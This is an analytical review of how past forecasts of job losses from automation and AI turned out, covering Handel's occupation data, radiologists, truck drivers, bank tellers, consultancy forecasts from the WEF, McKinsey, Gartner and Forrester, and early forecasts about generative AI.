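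After ChatGPT appeared, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what computers would soon be able to do. In their 2013 paper, they had given low risk scores to journalists, software engineers, art directors and architects, although they also wrote that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerizable. They had also cited chatbots' failure to pass for human as evidence that social skills were safe from automation.

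Frey and Osborne conceded that computers could now handle many online social interactions and creative work that recombines existing ideas. But they kept all three bottlenecks to automation in narrower forms. They thought people would still have the advantage in relationships that depend on meeting in person and in truly original work. They expected robots to stay mostly in controlled settings such as warehouses, because a hallucination that would be a nuisance in an essay can kill someone in a self-driving car.

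Frey and Osborne did not publish a new percentage. Meyer (2023), in *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology*, quotes Frey's explanation that the technology "still requires a human in the loop". Frey and Osborne expected it to make content easier to produce, so that less skilled workers could compete with experts. They compared generative AI to Uber, which let people drive a taxi without knowing a city's streets. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent, but their jobs did not disappear. This is a forecast about wages, which the 2013 ratings did not cover.

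In 2023 they also forecast that the limit of what language models could do might be "not too far from current models", which then meant GPT-4. They doubted that developers could find much more training data or would spend much more on computing. Models have improved enormously since then, so this forecast was too cautious. In 2013 they had expected too much too soon from machines that drive and handle objects, but had underestimated machines that write and converse, as they did again in 2023.

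The OECD had meanwhile changed its method. Its paper *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* used a new survey of AI experts to rate about 100 separate skills instead of whole occupations. It found that computers could now replace several advanced cognitive skills, but that highly skilled occupations as a whole were still less at risk than others. Frey and Osborne expected no widespread displacement, but they predicted that many occupations without in-person contact would vanish, including telemarketers, travel agents and call center operators.

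## Occupations singled out as about to disappear

Writers who warn about automation usually give particular jobs as examples, such as truck drivers, cashiers and fast-food workers. In 2022 Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected the occupations that widely cited works had used as examples and looked up how many people still worked in them. The bureau counts employment in 27 of these occupations, which together had 31.2 million jobs in 2008, about a fifth of the US total.

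### Twenty-seven examples

Employment in these occupations grew 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than total US employment, which grew 6.6 percent. The agency had projected growth of 7.8 percent for these occupations.

The total was accurate because two errors offset each other. Ten of the occupations, including janitors, truck drivers and translators, had been little affected by earlier computers, so any damage should have come from robots and AI. They grew 13.9 percent, more than the 8.7 percent the agency had expected. The other 17, including cashiers, programmers and journalists, had already been exposed to office software and the internet. They grew only 2.7 percent, compared with the expected 7.1 percent. The errors for individual occupations were much larger.

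| Occupation, 2008–18 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Surgeons, except eye surgeons | 17% | −30% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Freight and warehouse laborers | −1% | 28% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 14% | 30% |
| Customer service representatives | 18% | 32% |
| Interpreters and translators | 22% | 49% |

AI explains little of the two largest declines. Telemarketers lost work mainly because people joined do-not-call registries and screened their calls with caller ID. The agency attributes most of the decline in programmers to offshoring. New job titles may also have contributed, since the number of application software developers grew by 429,000, or 83 percent, in the same decade, while the number of programmers fell by 176,000. Handel thinks robots probably did not cause the decline in surgeons either,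 and some of the writers he cites expect surgical robots to assist surgeons rather than replace them.

Some of the warnings were based on machines that worked. In 2012 a San Francisco startup demonstrated a machine that made 350 hamburgers an hour and would supposedly pay for itself within a year. Some writers concluded that fast-food employment might fall by 25 to 50 percent by about 2030. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, yet the number of maids and housekeepers fell only 0.3 percent between 2008 and 2018.

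Other warnings exaggerated how much work was threatened. One writer said tax software did the jobs of hundreds of thousands of tax preparers, but the occupation never had 100,000 members. Others expected software that searches documents to replace lawyers, but lawyers spend only about 4 percent of their billed hours on document review.

Handel's test is limited because the decade he examined began before most of the warnings appeared and ended well before 2030, the horizon for many of them. The test shows that the predicted collapse had not begun by 2018, but it does not rule out a later one.

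### How often an occupation collapses

Knowing how often occupations shrink that much helps in judging a warning about one of them. Handel followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018 and converted their growth to a rate per decade. About 15 percent shrank by a quarter or more per decade, and these held 9 percent of all jobs in 1999. A loss of a quarter per decade adds up to 44 percent over twenty years, which is close to the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's estimate, that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. For that reading to be right, total employment would have to shrink about as fast as it had in occupations that held only 9 percent of jobs.

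Steep declines are even rarer in large occupations. Among occupations with more than 250,000 jobs, those that shrank by a quarter or more per decade held 5 percent of the jobs. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs, the share was 13 percent. Only 0.3 percent of the jobs in large occupations were in ones that halved in a decade.

The occupations singled out in this literature have so far been no more likely to decline steeply than occupations in general. Handel has 2008–18 figures for 26 of the 27, and four of them (telemarketers, programmers, surgeons and journalists) shrank by at least a quarter. That is 15 percent, the same as the rate for all occupations. The four held 3 percent of the group's jobs in 2008, while occupations that shrank this much held 9 percent of jobs in the whole economy.

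Even a skilled forecaster's warnings would often be wrong, because large job losses in an occupation are rare. Suppose 30 of 200 occupations will lose a quarter of their jobs within a decade. A forecaster flags 18 of those 30 (60 percent) and 34 of the other 170 (20 percent). Only 18 of the 52 warnings, about one in three, come true.

The occupations that did collapse lost jobs mostly to older technologies that had been spreading for decades and no longer attracted much comment. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of telephone operators fell 90 percent, typists 80 percent and data entry keyers 66 percent. Together, the occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs shed 4.4 million, or 3.8 percent of the jobs that existed in 1999.

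### Radiologists

Radiologists became the best-known example, though they are not among the 27 because the agency does not count them separately. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outdo them within five years. *Is the Singularity Near*, an article on a medical scanning website, also quotes his qualification that "it might be ten years".

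The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic reading of scans. His advice depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and who may sign a report, all subjects outside his expertise.

Hinton's advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown about 10 percent in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay in 2025 was $520,000 or $571,000, depending on the survey, and the lower figure is 48 percent above the 2015 average. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists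 obsolete*. Training takes five or six years after medical school, so students who followed the advice in 2016 would otherwise have become radiologists in the early 2020s, during a shortage.

The forecast about reading scans was partly right. In 2017 researchers released a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies now sell models that beat radiologists on tests for hundreds of diseases. But Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that most of these models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a broken rib. Their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Newer software handles broader tasks. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is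 not approval, to its program for drafting whole radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)).

Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36 percent of their time reading scans and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital with 100 radiologists would need 64. If doctors then ordered 56 percent more scans, it would need 100 again.

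Radiologists' productivity has risen by that much before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, it rose 27 percent for X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans, and the hospital laid off no radiologists. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose 60 percent, partly because doctors order more when results come back quickly. The 36 percent figure may be out of date, though. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

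Regulation and liability have probably protected radiologists more than the variety of their work has. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes and disputes the remark.

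Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that in September 2026 the company Vara received a certificate, valid in 32 countries, for software that reports on normal breast-screening scans with no radiologist involved. If hospitals in Europe now hire fewer radiologists, American rules will look like the main obstacle to replacing radiologists in the United States.

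An earlier episode suggests that the rules were not the only obstacle to automating radiology. The FDA approved software for detecting breast cancer in 1998, and Medicare encouraged its use by paying radiologists an extra $7 per scan. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

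In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, with radiologists becoming much more efficient. This forecast is more plausible, but he gives no date and doesn't say whether hospitals will need fewer radiologists or order more scans.

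Gans argues that the survival of such an exposed job should make people more confident that AI will not displace them. That inference is weak for most occupations, because no law requires a licensed human to make the final check on work such as a translation or an advertisement.

### Truck drivers and the left turn

Two economists had made the opposite mistake to Hinton's and expected too little of automation in driving. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, Levy and Murnane (2005) restated the argument of their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They argued that a computer can replace a person at a task if it can receive the necessary information in a usable form and if someone can express the processing as rules. The rules may be logical, such as checking whether a credit card matches a flight booking, or statistical, such as a formula that predicts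 mortgage defaults from 14 items on an application.

Levy and Murnane thought that turning a truck left against traffic met neither condition. The driver combines what he sees and hears with what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel, and he can't explain how he does it. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." They put writing a convincing legal brief in the same category.

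Within about six years, Google had seven self-driving cars that had covered 140,000 miles on public roads. A human driver sat in each but seldom intervened, according to American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It*. In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) called Levy and Murnane's book by far the best work on the subject when it appeared, and used it to show how quickly even careful judgments about computers go out of date.

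The two economists had already described a formula for predicting mortgage defaults, with rules derived from past cases. The same method later proved them wrong, because a machine that can learn to make a left turn from millions of examples does not need a programmer to explain how. They did not foresee how much more this method could do with more data and computing power.

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, Autor (2015) was still skeptical of self-driving cars. Google's cars relied on detailed, hand-prepared maps and returned control to the driver at unexpected detours, so Autor compared them to trains on invisible tracks. His description was fair at the time, but in 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Language models can now also draft legal briefs.

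In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that driverless trucks could reduce demand for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 percent by 2030. Frey and Osborne had already put transportation in the first wave of automation they predicted.

The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose 8.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, to almost 2 million, and reached about 2.2 million by 2024. It would have to fall about 11 percent a year to halve by 2030, and large occupations have almost never shrunk that fast.

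The delay occurred mainly because driverless freight arrived later than forecasters had assumed. The company Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston only in 2025, eight years after the 2017 estimate. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Fleet owners have little reason to dismiss drivers until a service like this covers their routes, so job losses could hardly have started by then.

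Forecasters also overestimated how many drivers the first driverless trucks could replace. Some counted 3 million threatened jobs, which included people who drive delivery vans and sell goods along their routes. Handel notes that heavy-truck drivers held only about 1.7 million of these jobs. Some of those drivers deliver cement or do other work that doesn't involve the long highway routes best suited to driverless trucks.

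Levy and Murnane were wrong about the technology, but someone who became a truck driver in 2004 because of their book would have had work for at least twenty years. Forecasters who predicted in 2017 that truck drivers would face mass layoffs understood the technology better, but their predictions were a worse guide to choosing a career.

### Bank tellers

Automated teller machines (ATMs) seemed certain to replace bank tellers. The first one in the United States opened on Long Island in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). In 1973 the *New York Times* reported a forecast that the machines would replace up to 75 percent of tellers, according to *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*, a post by the financial software company MX.

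Instead, the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, while the number of cash machines reached 400,000. Autor, drawing on work by the economist James Bessen, gives two reasons. A branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, which encouraged banks to open more branches. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

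This has become a standard example of the scale effect, but the numbers only partly support it. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. A one-third cut and a 40 percent increase would together leave banks with about 7 percent fewer tellers, so new branches offset most of the loss in those years, but probably not all of it. States and Congress were also lifting restrictions on branches at the time, so banks would have opened some of the new branches even if cash machines had not existed. Tellers' share of all jobs fell, because the workforce grew faster than the number of tellers.

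The number of branches stopped growing in 2010. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan report in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* that the country had more than 90,000 branches at the peak and has since lost about 20,000. Customers who bank by phone have little need for a nearby branch and readily move their savings to banks that pay more interest, so the branches that serve them earn less. Banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020, when the pandemic kept customers at home.

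The number of bank tellers has fallen nearly 30 percent since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. Cash machines had taken over one of a teller's tasks without closing branches, but mobile banking removed customers' reason to visit, and teller jobs disappeared as branches closed. In 2011, President Obama cited cash machines as an example of technology that lets businesses manage with fewer workers. His critics could correctly reply that the number of tellers had risen, although it was beginning to fall at the time.

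The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a 13 percent decline by 2035. If employment kept falling at its average rate since 2010, the decline would be about 21 percent. The agency may be repeating its old mistake of expecting an established decline to slow. Even so, about two-thirds as many tellers are employed now as in 1980, so the 1973 forecast is still far too high after half a century.

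### Ticket agents

The number of airline and other ticket agents fell 36 percent between 1999 and 2009. The agency nevertheless projected growth of 8 percent for 2008–18, but employment fell 20.5 percent. Assuming that the previous decade's decline would continue would have roughly halved the error.

Levy and Murnane's theory worked well for airline agents. Their first example of work that computers could take over was issuing boarding passes at an airport, which a kiosk can do by following explicit rules and sending unusual cases to a human agent. Passengers soon booked their trips online too, which removed much of the agents' remaining work. Lower costs did not help the agents as they had helped tellers, because an airline that sells more tickets through its website doesn't need to open more ticket counters.

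## Business and consultancy forecasts that came due between 2020 and 2025

Business groups and consultancies tend to forecast changes in millions of jobs or trillions of dollars. Even after the deadline, these forecasts are harder to check than one about a single occupation such as ticket agents, who can be counted. The best-known series began with the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016). The Forum, a Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, followed it with *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* and a 2020 edition, whose job figures are in the chapter *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025*.

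Three research and advisory firms also gave dates for their forecasts. In 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, estimated how many dollars new technologies could be worth in 2025. In 2014 the technology research firm Gartner forecast that software and robots would take over one job in three by 2025, as Barajas (2014) reported in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*. In 2015 its competitor Forrester forecast the loss of a million American sales jobs, and later reviewed that forecast in *Why Automation May Not Mean Workforce Reductions*.

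| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2016 | Net loss of 5.1 million jobs | 2020 | Too small to detect, and the pandemic intervened | Not checkable |
| World Economic Forum, 2018 | 75 million jobs lost, 133 million created | 2022 | Nobody counts these jobs | Not checkable |
| World Economic Forum, 2018 | Machines do 42% of work | 2022 | About 34%, by employers' estimates | Too high |
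| World Economic Forum, 2020 | 85 million jobs lost, 97 million created | 2025 | Nobody counts these jobs | Not checkable |
| World Economic Forum, 2020 | Machines do 47% of work | 2025 | 22%, plus a share of another 30% | Probably too high |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2013 | Knowledge-work automation worth over $5 trillion a year | 2025 | Nobody measures the benefit to consumers | Not checkable |
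| Gartner, 2014 | One in three jobs "converted" to machines | 2025 | US employment grew 12.9% from 2014 to 2024 | Wrong if "converted" means eliminated |
| Forrester, 2015 | 1 million US sales jobs lost | 2020 | 158,000 more jobs than in 2012 | Wrong |

### From 371 companies to a billion workers

The Forum's job numbers begin as answers to a questionnaire. In the first half of 2015, it asked executives at large employers, nearly half of them heads of human resources, how employment in each kind of job would change by 2020. It got answers from 371 companies with more than 13 million employees. It then multiplied the expected change in each family of jobs by the number of people who do such work. The executives expected office and administrative jobs to shrink by 4.91 percent, for example, and 96.9 million people held such jobs in the countries covered:

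96.9 million × 4.91% = 4.8 million jobs lost

Office jobs made up two-thirds of the 7.1 million jobs the Forum expected to disappear. It also expected 2 million new jobs, for a net loss of 5.1 million. The Forum labeled its percentages "compound growth rates", which a reader could easily take to be annual, but a decline of 4.91 percent a year would have eliminated more than 21 million office jobs in five years.

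The Forum's expected net loss of 5.1 million jobs was less than half of one percent of the roughly 1.08 billion workers in the job families it lists. That total is well below the 1.86 billion it gave as the workforce of its 15 economies, apparently because it had no comparable data for China. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, with far better data, was off by nearly 6 percent in a ten-year projection of total American employment. Nobody could have detected an effect as small as the one the Forum forecast in an ordinary year, let alone in 2020.

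ITIF's *False Alarmism*, a 2017 study of American occupations since 1850, called projections like the Forum's "either immaterial or inaccurate". ITIF added the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones, and found that this churn had recently fallen to about 10 percent of employment, the lowest on record. The Forum's projected gains and losses together come to under 1 percent. The figures differ partly because ITIF measured mostly over decades and the Forum used broad job families, which hide changes within them. Still, the Forum had announced "widespread disruption" from numbers that implied unusually little job change over the five years.

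Two years later the Forum forecast ten times as many job losses, but also a large net gain. The companies it surveyed, which together had just over 15 million workers, expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million by 2022. The Forum extrapolated these figures to large firms outside farming worldwide, scaling them up about 76 times to get 75 million jobs lost and 133 million added. According to WRAL TechWire, the Forum said the outlook was brighter because businesses now had a better sense of the opportunities.

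The net gain in the 2020 edition seems to depend on how the Forum scaled up the survey answers. Executives expected increasingly redundant roles to fall from 15.4 to 9 percent of their workforces and emerging ones to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 percent, so the old roles would lose more (6.4 points) than the new ones would gain (5.7 points). Yet the Forum estimated that 85 million jobs would be lost and 97 million created. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) forecast a net loss again, of 14 million jobs. The surveys covered different countries and firms, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but a forecast that switches between net loss and net gain twice in seven years is little use to a government planning for unemployment.

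No statistical agency records how many jobs disappear because of "a shift in the division of labour between humans and machines", so the forecast totals can't be checked. US data do allow a rough check of how fast executives expected the mix of jobs to change. In 2018 they expected emerging roles to gain 11 percentage points of employment in four years. In the United States, about that share of jobs shifted between occupations over the ten years from 2014 to 2024, for all reasons combined. If the American pace is typical, the executives surveyed in 2018 expected change more than twice as fast as it happened. Those surveyed in 2020 expected a shift of about 6 points in five years, which is close to the American pace.

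### What executives know

In its *Report Methodology*, the Forum describes the survey as capturing executives' "current planning and projections". Executives are a reasonable source on what their own firms intend to buy. They know much less about companies that don't exist yet, or about competitors that will shrink as their own firms grow. A survey of the French manufacturers that bought robots, for example, would have missed the jobs lost at their competitors.

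Large multinationals are also unusual employers. Oram (2018), in *The future of work goes beyond the predictions*, criticized the 2018 survey for covering a narrow range of the workforce. The Forum had acknowledged part of this problem in 2016, when it noted that it had little data on personal care jobs because big companies employ few people in them. It saw reason for optimism about those jobs, so its method was likely to understate job creation.

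Executives' answers about skills have also varied a good deal. In 2016 they expected 35 percent of workers' skills to face disruption, and in later surveys they expected more. In the *Skills outlook* chapter of the 2025 edition, the Forum attributes the higher figures to the pandemic and rapid technical advances. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because the figure had already reached 42 percent in 2018.

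### The machines' share of the work

The Forum also asked executives how the time spent on work tasks was divided between people and machines. It repeated the question in later surveys, so this forecast is the easiest in the series to check.

| Survey | Machines' share at the time | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% in 2022, more than half in 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% in 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% in 2027 |

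Executives surveyed by the World Economic Forum in 2018 expected the share of work tasks done by machines to rise 13 percentage points in four years, but it rose about 5 points in roughly that time. Those surveyed in 2020 expected a rise of 14 points in five years, and the share rose 1 point in the first three. The Forum acknowledged in 2023 that automation had gone more slowly than its respondents had expected.

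The 2025 edition used different categories. According to *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, employers estimated that people mainly did 47 percent of tasks, technology mainly did 22 percent, and the two together did 30 percent. The 2020 forecast that machines would do 47 percent would be right only if machines got credit for five-sixths of the shared work.

All of these figures, including those about the present, are opinions. Nobody times machines at work, and it is unclear what an hour of a computer's work would be. If a program sorts records in one second that would take a clerk a week, an executive could count one second or forty hours. In 2023 the World Economic Forum also mixed what machines can do with what they actually do, by asking what proportion of time "cannot be automated" and therefore falls to people. The answers are still good evidence that employers automated more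 slowly than they had planned.

In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), 73 percent of employers still planned to speed up automation, down from 80 percent in 2023. Most employers can make such plans every year while the share of work done by machines changes little, if projects run late or firms keep adding work that only people can do.

### Trillions of dollars in 2025

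McKinsey's 2013 report, *Disruptive technologies*, gave ranges for the yearly "economic impact" each technology could have by 2025. The ranges were $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion for automation of knowledge work (office and professional tasks that require judgment), $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion for advanced robotics, and $0.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion for autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles.

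These sums include consumer surplus, the difference between the most that customers would pay for something and what they do pay, so they are not measures of sales or GDP. Suppose a free program saves each of a million people 50 hours a year. If an hour is worth $20 to them, the impact is $1 billion, although no money changes hands and GDP may not change. If an hour is worth $10, the impact is half as large. To score the forecast, an evaluator would need to know how many hours people would have spent without the program and what those hours were worth, and nobody observes either.

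McKinsey equated its range for knowledge work with the output of 110 million to 140 million full-time workers, or a little under $48,000 per worker a year. Even if the full amount appeared in GDP, it would be only about 5 percent of world output, or roughly 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year over the twelve years to 2025. Given noise like that in American productivity data, a change of that size would take more than fifty years to detect.

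Adoption is easier to judge, at least for vehicles. Even at a generous $50,000 of benefits per vehicle each year, reaching the bottom of McKinsey's range would take four million driverless vehicles. In 2025 there were a few thousand driverless taxis, and regular driverless freight had only just begun. However, McKinsey also counted near-autonomous vehicles, so the crashes that automatic braking prevents belong in the total. Factories installed about twice as many robots in 2024 as ten years earlier. McKinsey was also right that computers would take on professional work in fields such as law, when many economists still thought such tasks were safe. These outcomes don't show whether the dollar ranges were correct.

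### One job in three

Peter Sondergaard, Gartner's head of research, forecast at the firm's annual conference in Orlando that one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines" by 2025. If he meant that the jobs would disappear, he was wrong by a wide margin. If the US had lost a third of its jobs between 2014 and 2024, it would have had to create 46 new jobs for every 100 it started with to match its actual employment growth.

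"Converted" can also mean "changed". Channel Daily News (2014) reported Gartner's clarification that its predictions were more about the changing relationship between people and machines. (The same article gave the deadline as 2015, about a year away.) On that reading, any job whose holder relies on clever software could count as converted, and no evidence could refute the forecast. Machines' share of work did reach about a third, but this is weak support for the forecast because it measures tasks rather than jobs, and employers had already put it at 29 percent in 2018.

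The press release that Gartner (2014) issued about the speech doesn't include the one-in-three figure. In it, Gartner also forecast that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50 percent fewer "business process workers" and would produce a 500 percent increase in "digital jobs". That increase would require digital jobs to grow 57 percent a year for four years. The release doesn't define either group of workers or give a starting number, so these forecasts can't be checked either. The share of US employment in the nearest official category, computer and mathematical occupations, rose only 0.6 percentage points in ten years.

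### Forrester checks its own forecast

In *Death Of A (B2B) Salesman* (2015), Forrester forecast that 1 million American business-to-business salespeople would lose their jobs by 2020 because companies could research and order supplies online without talking to a salesperson. Forrester later found that there were 158,000 more of these jobs in 2020 than in 2012, despite the pandemic.

Companies rarely publish reviews like this one, in which Forrester explained what it had got wrong. It had assumed that online ordering would work as well for services as for goods, and it had not allowed for how fast companies' purchases of services would grow. Jobs in selling services and in sales management increased, while jobs selling goods fell slightly. The worst losses among sales representatives were in wholesale, an industry with almost no job growth, while expanding industries hired more of them. Software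 spending varied widely between industries and was only very loosely related to job gains or losses.

Telemarketing had the largest decline of any occupation, which Forrester offers as evidence that low-paid, simple sales jobs are easier to automate. Do-not-call registries and caller ID probably caused more of the decline. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the original forecast, because Forrester had predicted gross job losses but checked the net change. Hiring at other companies may well have offset some of the jobs that salespeople lost to websites.

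Forrester concludes from this that businesses should be cautious about expecting AI to affect jobs more than earlier technologies did. One failed forecast about ordering websites is weak evidence for that. Salespeople kept their jobs partly because websites couldn't handle complicated sales, and software that can hold a conversation may not have the same limitation.

### Striking numbers and planning scenarios

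Thibodeau (2014), in *One-Third of All Jobs Will Go to Robots or Software by 2025*, described Gartner's speech as "Gartner being provocative, as it typically is" at the start of its major conference. Gartner advised the audience of more than 8,500 technology managers to start building "talent for the digital organization of 2020", and it sells that kind of advice. According to CIO's *Smart Machines Could Cost Tech Industry Millions of IT Jobs*, Gartner had earlier complained that 60 percent of chief executives dismissed as a "futurist fantasy" the idea that machines would absorb millions of middle-class jobs within 15 years. The Forum ran its 2016 survey with support from Adecco, ManpowerGroup and Mercer, which sell recruitment or personnel services.

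None of this proves that anyone distorted a number. The incentive is also toward large numbers more than gloomy ones. For example, the headline of the Forum's 2018 press release combined *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) with a forecast of 58 million net new jobs.

Publicity for forecasts tends to omit the reports' caveats. The Forum wrote in 2018 that readers should treat its global totals "with caution", since they covered only part of the world's employment, and called them "one set of estimates", but the press release described the 133 million new jobs as "expected". McKinsey's 2013 figures were for potential impact, but an article on the McKinsey Global Institute's work says that automating knowledge work "will generate" more than $5 trillion in 2025.

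Defenders of these documents can say they are planning scenarios. The Forum described its 2016 report as a "call to action", and a company can sensibly prepare for something that will probably not happen. If workers retrain because of a warning and keep their jobs, the absence of the predicted losses does not count against the forecast. This defense is fair for McKinsey's ranges and the Forum's cautious wording in 2018, but poor for Gartner, which gave one number and said it would happen.

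Planners need to know how likely each outcome is and what would bring it about, but most of these forecasts, even as scenarios, leave this out. Without it, a company can't tell whether to prepare 5 percent of its staff for new work or 50 percent. Preparing for the wrong scenario can also hurt a company. A supplier that dismissed its sales staff in 2015 because of Forrester's forecast would have had to compete for salespeople with the many companies that were hiring more of them.

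## Early results for forecasts about generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, bankers, economists and company heads have forecast how generative AI will affect employment and productivity. None of the main forecasts has reached its final deadline, so the verdicts in the table are as of early December 2026.

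| Forecast | Due | Latest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson, in a bet with Robert Gordon: US labor productivity grows over 1.8% a year from 2020 | End of 2029 | 2.3% a year so far | On course |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023: AI adds almost 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years | Ten years after wide adoption | 2.4% growth in the latest year, against 1.5% a year in 2007–19 | Not yet due |
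| Daron Acemoglu, 2024: AI raises TFP by at most 0.66% in total | 2034 | Effect too small to detect | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: unemployment of 10 to 20% | 2026 to 2030 | 4.0% in November 2026 | Missed at the early date, final date not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone | 2026 to 2030 | A fall of 6 to 16% among young workers in exposed occupations by 2025 | Not yet due |
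| US workers, 2026: a 20% chance of losing their job to AI | March 2028 | About 142,000 announced job cuts attributed to AI in 11 months | Not yet due, far off course |
| Executives, 2026: AI raises productivity 1.4% and cuts employment 0.7% | About 2029 | Most report no effect so far | Not yet due |

### The claims and their dates

In March 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could automate a quarter of the work done in the United States and Europe, and that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide was exposed to automation. They expected AI to replace only about 7 percent of American workers and to assist 63 percent, though many headlines reported the estimate as 300 million lost jobs. They also expected AI to raise annual growth in labor productivity by almost 1.5 percentage points over ten years. That period begins when AI is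 widely adopted, so a defender of the forecast can keep postponing the deadline.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He was urging governments and companies to prepare, and he said only that this "could" happen. Unlike the Ad Hoc Committee of 1964, though, he gave figures and a time frame for unemployment.

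Brynjolfsson and Gordon made their bet before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, bet that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon, the skeptic of the 1990s "new economy", bet that it would not. They agreed in advance on the measure, the threshold and the date, so the bet will be easy to settle, but the result will not show whether AI was responsible.

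### Acemoglu's estimate, factor by factor

The most cautious of the well-known forecasts is in Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024. Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting that gives the effect of small cost savings on the whole economy:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

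If a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity rises 0.1 percent. Acemoglu used four numbers to estimate the share of costs affected and how much cheaper the tasks would become.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, weighted by pay | 19.9% | Ratings of tasks from early 2023 |
| Share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
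| Labor cost saved on each task | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labor's share of the task's total cost | About 53.5% | Industry data |

The first two factors give the share of tasks affected, and the last two give the saving:

19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks

27% × 53.5% = 14.4% of cost

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu's first estimate was a total for ten years, equal to less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the total to 0.53 percent, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn and he expected smaller savings on harder ones.

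Goldman Sachs's figure is for labor productivity, so it can't be compared directly with a TFP figure. If firms add capital in step with output, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent raises labor productivity by about 1.2 percent (0.66 ÷ 0.535), or 0.12 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs's estimate is roughly twelve times as large.

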